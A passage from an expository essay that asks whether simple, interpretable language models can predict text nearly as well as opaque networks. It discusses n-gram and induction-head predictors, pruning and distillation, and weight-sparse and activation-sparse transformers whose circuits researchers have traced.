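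The proof constructs a sequence that a given predictor gets wrong at every digit. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the digits before it. The program that generates this sequence is only the predictor plus a few lines that flip its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor 1,000 bits long therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and one that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be about a million bits long. The same construction works against predictors that output probabilities, with each digit being the one given the lower probability.

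A language model has to predict human writing, which wasn't written to defeat a particular program. It doesn't have to learn every sequence up to some limit. For a single sequence, Legg proves results that favour simple predictors. If a million random digits repeat forever, no short program can generate them, but a short program can predict them by finding the repetition and copying from it.

He also describes one short predictor that eventually learns any sequence whose digits a program can generate reasonably fast (the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps). The predictor runs every program up to a certain length and follows the first one that matches the digits so far. Predicting the hundredth digit this way can take about 6 × 10^60 steps, so the predictor has no practical use. But if all English text were one such sequence, this short program would eventually predict it, and the theorem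 about powerful predictors couldn't rule that out.

Legg's measure counts the length of the program but not the text it reads. The copying program can be short because it can look up the random digits already in the sequence. Similarly, a short text predictor could look up millions of facts if it could consult everything written so far. One readable kind of text predictor works almost exactly like this.

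### Predicting text by counting

An *n-gram model* predicts the next token by counting. A 5-gram model finds every place in its training text where the last four tokens appear in sequence, and gives each possible next token a probability equal to the share of those places where it came next. Anyone can check a prediction by looking at those places in the text.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the fixed limit on n-gram length. Their model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also appears in the training text and counts what follows it there. They built it from 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and tested it on held-out documents after removing training documents that overlapped with them. The model assigned the actual next token a probability above 50% at 47% of positions, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Where it matched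 at least the last 15 tokens, that share was above 75%.

These figures are accuracies, but the Rashomon set for text depends on the loss. Liu and colleagues don't calculate a loss for the counts alone, because a token that never followed the matched passage gets a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. At more than half of positions, the training text contains only one continuation, which gets all the probability and is wrong about a quarter of the time. So the actual token gets a probability of zero at one position in eight or more. Mixing in 1% of uniform guessing makes the loss finite, but each of these positions then has a loss of about 15.4 nats, which adds 1.9 nats to the average. That is more than the irreducible loss of 1.69 nats in the Chinchilla formula. Better *smoothing*, which reserves some probability for continuations found after shorter matches, would reduce the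 penalty, but the reduction would have to be enormous to bring the model within 0.01 nats of a good network.

The model is also far larger than the network it would replace, even though its rule for making predictions is simple. The index takes 7 bytes per token of training text, or about 2.5 terabytes here, and a complete 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. A network with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes.

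Even with all that text, the counts are a poor way to predict facts. Liu and colleagues report that the model completes long words, common phrases and names well once they have begun, but predicts the first token of a name badly, probably because it uses too little of the context. The training text may state where someone studied, but in a sentence that shares no long phrase with the one being completed. To use that fact, a predictor has to connect passages that are about the same thing but worded differently, which exact matching can't do.

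The counts do contain information that the networks lack. When Liu and colleagues mixed them into the predictions of neural language models, *perplexity* (the exponential of the loss) fell by up to 73%, which corresponds to a 1.3-nat drop in loss. With a gain that large, the network alone would be well outside a tolerance of 0.01 nats in a class that includes such mixtures. The mixtures don't help us find a readable replacement, because they still contain the whole network.

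### Readable models that borrow from transformers

Transformers have their own mechanism for matching and copying, the *induction head*. This circuit of two attention layers searches the current document for an earlier passage like the present one and copies the token that followed it. Earlier analyses treated it as exact matching and plain counting. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that such a circuit can also match approximately, and that its estimates then resemble those of classical n-gram models with smoothing. So at least one useful part of a transformer can do a computation that people already understand.

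Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) built a separate predictor on this idea in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*. It searches the input for similar passages, using both exact and approximate matches. An early version was about 20 percentage points more accurate than infini-gram on text from the Pile when the training text was a smaller collection of web pages. It narrowed but did not close the gap to GPT-2, a network from 2019.

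Much of the value of approximate matching comes from connecting passages with different wording, which exact counting can't do. However, this step is also the hardest to interpret, because the model computes similarity with a neural network. A reader can see which earlier passage the model copied from, but would have to understand the network to learn why that passage scored as similar.

### Whether different kinds of model agree

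Semenova and colleagues take similar performance across several different learning methods as a sign of a large Rashomon set. They tested the idea on 38 tabular datasets with logistic regression, CART trees, random forests, boosted trees and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth 7 for each split of the data, with a tolerance of 5 points.

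Semenova and colleagues found that the five methods scored within about 5 points of one another on every dataset where the ratio was relatively large. But all five also did well on some datasets where the ratio was small. Similar scores therefore only suggest a large Rashomon set, while clearly different scores are better evidence that the ratio is small.

"Large" meant a ratio of around 10^−39, and "small" meant 10^−42 or less. Both are far below the 10% that Parikh cites, presumably because the class of depth-7 trees is so large. By the earlier rule for scattered simple models, these ratios correspond to about 130 and 140 bits, so in either case a class of models that each fit on an index card could be big enough. The toy network, even with 90% of its weights free, comes to 332 million bits, far beyond this range.

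The test is informative only if the methods are different and some of them are simple. In the tabular experiments, the simple methods are logistic regression and CART. If ten companies each train a transformer and get about the same loss, that is no evidence about models simple enough to fit on a page. For text, the methods would have to include n-gram counting, readable methods derived from it, and several kinds of deep network.

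The main deep alternatives to the transformer are *recurrent networks*, which carry a summary of fixed size from token to token, and *state-space models*, a newer family that works in a similar way but trains faster. These deep networks and transformers come close to one another on several measures. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state-space model, in 2023 and reported that a version with 3 billion weights outperformed transformers of the same size. Allen-Zhu and Li found that several transformer designs stored nearly 2 bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures. A later part of their series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), compares architectures after only 100 exposures because longer training usually brings them to similar levels.

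They differ more in how well they learn from the text in their input. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) tests whether a model can learn an artificial language from examples in its input, and transformers do this best. Adding simple n-gram counting heads to 340-million-weight models of several architectures, including transformers, improved both this ability and their prediction of ordinary text.

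The overall pattern is the opposite of the one in the credit data, where logistic regression beat an 8-layer neural network and a tree with seven leaves nearly matched it. With text, the deep architectures perform similarly and the readable methods do much worse, even with terabytes of text to search. The tabular experiments give no reason to expect a large Rashomon ratio when simple and complex methods perform so differently. Rudin describes the same contrast in her 2025 essay, writing that enormously complex networks dominate language and vision but have made no progress on many noisy problems.

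The agreement among deep networks suggests that many good models exist, but they may all be opaque. Semenova and colleagues themselves illustrate how a large Rashomon set can contain no simple models if those models are clustered in a different part of the large class. Readable text predictors do seem to be clustered, since nearly all of them work by matching recent tokens with earlier text.

This evidence covers only the readable models that people have built, and better ones may exist. Rudin defends small trees by arguing that CART searched for them badly. N-gram models may deserve a similar defence, because plain counting doesn't optimise anything and companies have spent far more on transformers than anyone has spent on readable alternatives. The early induction-head model's 20-point gain over infini-gram shows that readable models had room to improve. Still, the second premise needs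 a reason to expect a simple model close to each good network, and so far neither approximation theory nor the experiments provide one for text in general.

### Narrower tasks

A defender of the argument can aim to replace a language model only for a single narrow job. Many people use language models for jobs like sending complaints to the right department or checking whether a medical note mentions an allergy. A model for such a job doesn't need to store unrelated facts, such as people's birthdays. Its output is one of a few labels, so the loss can be the share of mistakes, and a tolerance of one percentage point has a clear meaning. People often disagree about the labels, which adds the kind of noise that the argument relies on.

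A few words may carry most of the information in such a task. A scorecard could list 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 and assign each word one of 16 point values. This scorecard takes fewer than 300 bits to specify and fits on an index card. A rule that adds three points for the word "refund" makes sense to the person who handles complaints, unlike a rule about position 500 in a document.

Rudin's work on New York's manholes is a partial precedent, because logistic regression did as well as complex methods on data that included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. Because the power engineers could read the models, their comments helped her team correct the dataset, which made the predictions more accurate. However, logistic regression takes columns of numbers as input, so somebody first had to decide what to extract from the tickets, and that step can involve much of the difficulty of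 understanding language.

The many-methods test is easy to run on a task like this. A developer can train a scorecard, a small tree, boosted trees and a fine-tuned language model on the same labelled documents. If they all score within a point or two of each other, a readable model is probably good enough, and it may be worth looking for a better readable one. If the language model is ten points ahead, the labels probably depend on things that word counts miss. For example, "I can't say the service was bad" contains the word "bad" but is hardly a complaint.

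Success on narrow tasks would support the argument only for those tasks. For each one, someone has to identify the task in advance, obtain labels and search for a simple model. People also use chatbots for requests that nobody anticipated, which a collection of scorecards can't handle.

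## Why a simple model need not be interpretable, and a large one need not be opaque

A scorecard that sorts complaints by 20 familiar words is both small and easy to understand. The argument's third premise is that small models are generally easy to understand. The existence theorems don't establish this premise, because they measure only the size or capacity of a model class. In her 2025 essay, Rudin moves from simplicity to interpretability with an example about polynomials. A large ball of good polynomials may include some of lower degree, which she describes as "simpler, more interpretable, functions".

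Lowering the degree of a polynomial in one variable makes it easier to understand. Going from degree 3 to degree 2 leaves three coefficients instead of four, and the graph becomes a parabola, which most people can sketch. In 1,000 variables, the same step cuts the number of coefficients from about 168 million to 501,501, but nobody could tell what the new polynomial does by reading it.

The seven-leaf credit tree is easier to understand because it is small and because its columns have names. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes tabular data as data in which every feature means something on its own, unlike "raw" data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is not useful by itself. A network that reads raw text has to compute its own unnamed intermediate quantities, so even a small model of text may use terms that nobody understands.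 The same survey says that people who build models generally wouldn't equate interpretability with sparsity, so the premise is best read as a rule of thumb for tables.

Even for tabular data, a simpler model is not always more interpretable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives good reasons to prefer short rules, including that they are easier to falsify, but also cites studies in which human experts preferred longer ones. Those preferences are only mild evidence, since a longer rule may be more convincing without being better understood. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) says that a model's complexity is often a misleading proxy for its interpretability.

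### Following the whole model, its parts or one prediction

"Understanding a model" can mean several things. The strictest standard in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Another is that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, even if there are too many to keep in mind. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) borrows the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between not knowing how a model functions as a whole and not knowing how it produced a particular output. Someone might therefore follow a single prediction without understanding the rest of the model.

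The seven-leaf tree meets all of these standards, but a bigger tree may not. A full tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, but any one prediction takes only 20 tests. A loan officer could check a decision in a few minutes but never learn the whole tree. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree, or a long enough list of rules, could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Three hard cases

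A short program can be hard to predict. Consider one that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232. Nobody has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

The program is simple by any formal measure, and anyone who can do arithmetic can follow each instruction and check a short run. However, Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, cites a proposal that people understand something to the extent that they can anticipate its consequences without calculating. By that test, even mathematicians don't fully understand this program. Legg's short predictor, which runs every program up to a certain length, is a more extreme case. A programmer can read its rule in a minute, but a single prediction can take more than 10^60 steps,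 too many for anyone to follow.

Infini-gram, which predicts text by finding and counting earlier passages, is close to a huge lookup table. Its 2.5-terabyte index is not simple. But Lipton suggests judging a model's size separately from the computation behind each prediction, and here that computation is short. Anyone who can read the language can check it without training in machine learning.

Reading the whole table would take one person about 2,000 years at 250 words a minute without a break, but it can be searched in a way that a network's weights cannot. Someone who wants to know how the model will continue sentences about a certain medicine can find every passage that mentions it. This is less than understanding the whole model but far more than understanding one prediction.

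Suppose a shallow decision tree has seven leaves and tests such as "unit 1,874 is above 0.31", where the units are unnamed features in a neural network that processes the complaint. With 4,096 units and 256 possible thresholds, the six tests take about 120 bits to write down. The tree itself is tiny, but the full model is enormous because it includes the network that computes the tree's inputs.

This case is the most damaging to the third premise. There might be thousands of good trees built on those units, including a tiny one, as the theorems predict, but even the tiny tree would be unreadable. A complaints clerk could see which branch a complaint took but not why. Lipton says that anonymous features disqualify a model from having understandable parts. An engineer who discovered that unit 1,874 responds to requests for refunds could read the test that uses that unit. The discovery would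 make the tree more interpretable without changing it, so interpretability can't depend on size alone.

### What compression shows

Developers routinely make smaller versions of language models that work nearly as well, to save money. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. *Distillation* trains a smaller network to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one.

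The clearest result on pruning comes from networks for other tasks. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin showed that pruning can uncover a small subnetwork that, when trained by itself, reaches about the same test accuracy as the full network in about as many steps. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau applied a version of the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their values from early in training. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights were left and accuracy was unchanged. With 10% left, accuracy had fallen by about one percentage point. They showed that a much sparser near-optimal model exists by training one.

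The figures for language models are less impressive. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) prunes a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. The researchers first removed 50% of the weights but settled on 30% because the model reasoned much better at that level. The pruned model's average benchmark score was 64.1, well above those of two methods that store each weight in 4 bits. But those methods make the model four times smaller, compared with only 1.4 times for the pruning. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues that compression harms language models more as they get larger. If so, the largest models would tolerate less compression.

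For distillation, there are figures in terms of loss. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a copy with half the layers. The losses here are the logarithms of the perplexities they report:

| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 6 |
| Weights | 124 million | 82 million |
| Loss on short children's stories (nats per token) | 2.45 | 2.87 |
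| Loss on Wikipedia text (nats per token) | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Accuracy at choosing who receives a gift | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy at choosing a later year | 94.0% | 87.3% |

The gap in loss is about 0.4 nats, forty times the tolerance of 0.01, so DistilGPT-2 is far outside the Rashomon set. Both models are also old and small. Better training can narrow the gap. In one case, a network of 300 million weights kept 83% of the advantage of the eight networks it imitated. Together with the pruning results, this is reasonable evidence that large networks are bigger than they need to be, which supports the claim that simpler near-equivalents exist, at least if "simpler" means fewer weights or bits.

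Pruning and quantization do little to make a model easier to understand. An 8-billion-weight model with 30% of its weights removed still has 5.6 billion. Storing the original model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 shrinks the file from 16 gigabytes to 4, but it leaves the same number of weights in the same arrangement, and rounding them doesn't show what they do.

Frankle and Bau tested whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret. They thought it might help, by removing weights that obscured a simpler function, or hurt, by forcing the network to represent its concepts with fewer weights. For each of 2,048 units, they compared the parts of images where the unit was most active with areas that people had labelled as particular objects, textures or scenes. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap exceeded 5% of the combined area, a lenient standard. The number of interpretable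 units hardly changed until accuracy began to fall, so removing five-sixths of the weights neither helped nor hurt interpretability.

*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports a more favourable result, in which the share of interpretable neurons in one layer rose with each stage of pruning, even though the researchers had reset the remaining weights to their random starting values. But they measured this before retraining the network, so the result doesn't show that a sparser model is more interpretable once it is accurate.

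Compression can make a model harder to understand, because what people have learned about the original may not apply to the copy. Researchers had found that GPT-2 uses a circuit of 24 attention heads to complete a sentence like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", but 19 of those heads are in layers that DistilGPT-2, the compressed copy, doesn't have. DistilGPT-2 picks the right name only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour the name it has seen twice, but they didn't test this.

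The circuit for choosing a later year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", survived in DistilGPT-2 but moved to a different layer. A head in layer 4 does the comparison that a head in layer 9 does in GPT-2, with very similar attention patterns (an average correlation of 0.945). Faumi and Sumanathilaka needed the same tools to find the circuit in the small model as in the large one. The overall loss did not show that this circuit had moved and the other had disappeared.

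*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) makes a similar point about rounding. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that break a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. It also describes a pruning study by Borobia and others, in which rare features survived better than common ones and a feature's survival did not necessarily predict whether it mattered to the output. Anyone who has labelled a large model's features would therefore have to check the labels again after compressing the model.

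Compressing a model doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes good explanations as ones that compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. That seems right, but a compressed description isn't always a good explanation. A zip file of a novel is shorter than the novel and contains the same words, yet nobody can read it without unpacking it. A good explanation compresses the facts into terms its audience already knows, whereas pruning and rounding shrink a model without taking the audience into account.

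### What "interpretable" could mean for a language model

In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, published on 19 August 2026, Rudin said that nobody can yet build an interpretable large language model because "we don't know what interpretability means for them". She wants researchers to work on this in the future.

The remark fits her general approach. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Training then means minimising

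average loss + C × interpretability penalty

where C sets how much accuracy to give up for a lower penalty. For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of leaves. For a language model, nobody knows what to put there. Until someone does, the claim that the Rashomon set contains an interpretable language model is hard to test, because there is no agreed way to recognise one.

*Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* defines interpretation as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships either in the data or learned by the model. What is relevant depends on the problem and the audience. A programmer may want help fitting a piece of generated code into a project, and a doctor may want to know whether to trust a diagnosis. The definition is broad enough to include a chatbot's explanations of its own answers, which the paper warns may be baseless. Interpretation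 in this sense is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to follow the model's computation.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. This rules out plausible explanations added afterwards. But the test presupposes that the components are interpretable. The uninterpreted units of an ordinary network are also part of the computation, and changing them also changes the output.

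Räz's criticism goes deeper, because he doubts that interpretability has a single scale. He compares several kinds of model and finds that interpretability depends on the number of inputs, the size of the model, how curved its response to each input is, and how the inputs interact. People also understand different models in different ways. Anyone who knows the effect of raising one input at one point in a linear model knows it everywhere. In a tree, a reader can't infer what happens in one region from what happens in another, and so has to begin with how the tree divides up the inputs. Two models of the same size can therefore be readable for unrelated reasons, or one can be readable and the other not.

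Räz still thinks people can say quite clearly what makes a particular kind of model interpretable. He compares this to mathematics, where proofs use very different methods but mathematicians can check each one. Making a language model smaller addresses only one of his four dimensions, because a pruned network still processes thousands of tokens and combines them in complicated ways.

### What a language model could offer and what its users need

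A good general-purpose language model is very unlikely to meet the strictest standard, because it has to hold at least hundreds of thousands of facts, too many for anyone to take in at once, however well its designers organised it. Understanding its parts is more realistic, since a reader could look up one component at a time if each had a name and a limited job. Putting the parts together would still be difficult. Gao and colleagues say that experiments on a trained network's components give detailed findings that are hard to combine into an account of its overall behaviour.

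Even a single prediction is hard to follow in an ordinary network. A model with 8 billion weights uses nearly all of them for every token. A person who did one multiplication a second would need about 250 years to check a single token, and an answer may contain hundreds. To follow a prediction, people need either a summary of the computation or a model in which only a few components matter at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* offers a kind of summary. Its 8-billion-weight model, Steerling-8B, attributes any group of generated tokens to words in the input, to human-understandable concepts and to training data.

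How much explanation is enough depends on the user. Grote discusses doctors who use a model to help with diagnosis. They have to decide when to overrule it, so they need to know whether the factors behind a particular patient's result make medical sense. An explanation of that one prediction could show this, provided it is faithful to the computation. Grote argues that patients mostly don't need such explanations and are better served by general information about how the model works, from their doctor or a consent form.

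A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know in advance which features the model can use. Grote describes systems that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, many of which relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a system may fail at a hospital that takes its X-rays differently. Checking individual predictions might eventually reveal the problem, but only if someone happened to check the right cases. Anyone responsible for a chatbot has the same need, because the chatbot will receive requests nobody has tested.

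These users need a model with parts they can name, search and test, even if the whole model doesn't fit on a page. Grote takes a similar view of medicine, where he doubts that very simple architectures are feasible and has more hope for neural networks with interpretable components built in. For most tabular problems, Rudin and colleagues prefer a model whose full calculations people can understand to one they can only partly understand. With text, a good model may allow only partial understanding, and the value of that understanding depends on which parts people can understand and whether those parts affect the output.

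## Language models trained with few connections or other readable structure

Researchers can search a finished language model for parts they can name and test, or train a model to have such parts from the start. Steerling-8B, for example, was trained to route its predictions through named concepts. Other researchers try to make more of the computation readable, including the steps that lead up to a prediction. A single such model that predicts text nearly as well as an ordinary one would show that an interpretable near-optimal model exists.

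### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, each neuron has connections to thousands of others, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by training networks with very few connections. (This is a different group from the Gao and colleagues who proposed the test for intrinsic interpretability.)

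The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code that larger OpenAI models wrote. After every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The share of weights allowed to be nonzero starts at 100% and usually falls to its final level over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also limits the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes for a particular input, so that only about a quarter are nonzero at a time.

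One component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, stays dense. It adjusts the prediction according to how often the second token in a pair follows the first. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is large but easy to read, like the index of an n-gram model, and it removes the need to store these frequencies in the sparse weights.

### How pruning isolates a circuit

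Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to measure how readable the models were. In each task, a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do each task.

The researchers attached an on-off switch to every *node*, meaning a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. They then trained the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes small. A switched-off node outputs its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer.

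The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them (the *edges*) form the circuit for that task. The main measure of interpretability is the average number of edges across the 20 tasks, with fewer being better. Since this measures only simplicity, the researchers also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a working day on each.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. After print("hello, the model therefore has to choose a double mark. The published circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes its steps in plain terms:

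1. The opening token activates one channel if it contains a single quotation mark and another if it contains a double one.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels. One neuron is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. In a later layer, an attention head finds the earlier token on which the detector is active and copies the recorded type to the current position. It ignores the words in between.
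4. A positive value makes the double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes the single one more likely.

A person who knows these steps can predict what the model will do with a new piece of quoted text. Gao and colleagues report that the circuit does the task almost perfectly when the rest of the model is switched off. Removing a task's circuit from the full model generally makes the model much worse at that task.

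They also tested a simplification in the third step. An attention head decides where to copy from by comparing a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token. In this circuit the query appears to be the same for every input, and fixing it at a constant value raised the loss on the whole training distribution by only 0.000026 nats per token.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because of the other 32, even this clean example isn't a separate program inside the model, but 41 connections are few enough for a person to check one by one.

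### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 50 give 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They could also make it mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long nested lists also misled dense models of similar ability.

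This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit diagram. It comes close to the test Räz cites, which is whether someone can anticipate consequences without calculating. The result for dense models also suggests that people can learn something about unreadable models from a readable one.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

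### The trade-off between loss and circuit size

Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Because the losses were similar, the smaller circuits don't come from the sparse model being worse at predicting code.

Among models with the same total number of weights, including zeros, sparser ones had smaller circuits but a higher loss. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same lowered the loss and shrank the circuits. The larger network has more places to put each connection and fewer connections per neuron.

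Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a developer can't count on further training to make a model both better and more readable.

### Which Rashomon set the sparse models belong to

A sparse network belongs to the class of all networks with the same layout, since weights can be zero. But at a fixed size, sparsity raises the loss, so the best model in that class is presumably dense. The sparse network could therefore be well outside the class's Rashomon set.

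The large sparse network matches the loss of a smaller dense model, so it counts as near-optimal if the tolerance is measured from that dense model. In this sense, developers can find a readable model by moving to a larger model class. However, a developer with the resources to train the large sparse network could use them to train a dense model that predicts better than both.

The result on the credit data was stronger, because the seven-leaf tree came close to the best model anyone had fitted. An equivalent result for text would require sparse models to come close to the best dense models of the same total size. Gao and colleagues show that sparse models improve as they grow, but not that they come that close to dense models.

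The number of good models doesn't predict that a sparse one will be among them either. Suppose a sparse network has 10 million nonzero weights among a billion possible positions. Specifying their positions takes about 80 million bits, and specifying their values at 16 bits each takes another 160 million, for a total of 240 million. The rule of thumb for randomly scattered simple models requires 332 million bits even in the more favourable toy network with a billion weights. The evidence that good sparse models exist therefore comes from training them.

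Gao and colleagues get simpler circuits by making the whole model class larger and allowing only a few weights to be nonzero, whereas the original argument moves to a smaller class.

### Whether the small circuits are real

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other two tasks.

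Drori then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model has to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. A commenter on the post suggests that when pruning can switch off many nodes, it can pick ones whose effects cancel in the way the task requires. If so, a small circuit could be partly a product of the search.

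Another experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". If the two people are always of opposite sexes, a circuit can predict the pronoun from either name. Drori pruned the model on such sentences and then tested the circuits on sentences with two men or two women. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none because they used the wrong name, which the full model evidently didn't do.

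These results cast more doubt on the circuit size measure than on sparse training, and Drori draws the same distinction. Drori's pruning also set inactive nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average value. Drori found that zeros usually gave smaller circuits but thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes even for the task of choosing "he" or "she". *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using networks with about 416 million weights, trained to suggest steps in mathematical proofs.

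Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning. They set one nonzero weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. It must also work on text that was not used to write it.

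| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one does six times better, which is good evidence that sparsity makes weights easier to interpret, although the comparison doesn't match the models for loss. Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Such a rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

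### Letting few neurons respond at once

Another approach limits how many neurons can be active on a given token, without limiting the connections between them. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed SoLU, an activation function that damps weaker neurons when others respond strongly. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, it increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it could hide neurons that respond to several concepts rather than remove them.

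Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) use a stricter limit in *Sparse Transformer*. Their small model of children's stories has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in a layer can respond to a token. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer. Based on the layer sizes they give, the readable model has about 22 million weights, excluding those for the vocabulary, compared with 4 million for the dense one.

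In a test of readability, a language model described each of 100 neurons based on the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense one; random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 66.7%, so the sparse model's advantage comes mostly from sparsity rather than width.

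Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits behind 15 further predictions. In 14 cases, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability of the predicted word, and the median was 12. For instance, 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Some respond to words such as "for" and "something", others to a character being hungry, and the later ones to verbs. These circuits contain no attention heads, so they don't explain how information moves between words.

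By training 35 versions, Korznikov and colleagues were able to fit a formula for the loss:

L = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the width of each layer as a multiple of 256 neurons, and K is the number of neurons that may be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 at the same width raises the loss by about 3%, or 0.045 nats for the main model. Making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. This is the clearest measurement of a trade-off that eases with size.

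The formula predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose measured loss was 1.466, so it isn't accurate enough to show that a model is within a tolerance of 0.01 nats. The wider models also wasted more of their capacity. At twice the main model's width, with the same eight active neurons, 22.9% of the neurons almost never activated.

The researchers also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed the roles of about 150 neurons in the sparse one. This supports Rudin's suspicion that an opaque model can have a more readable counterpart that behaves similarly, but here the readable one is larger.

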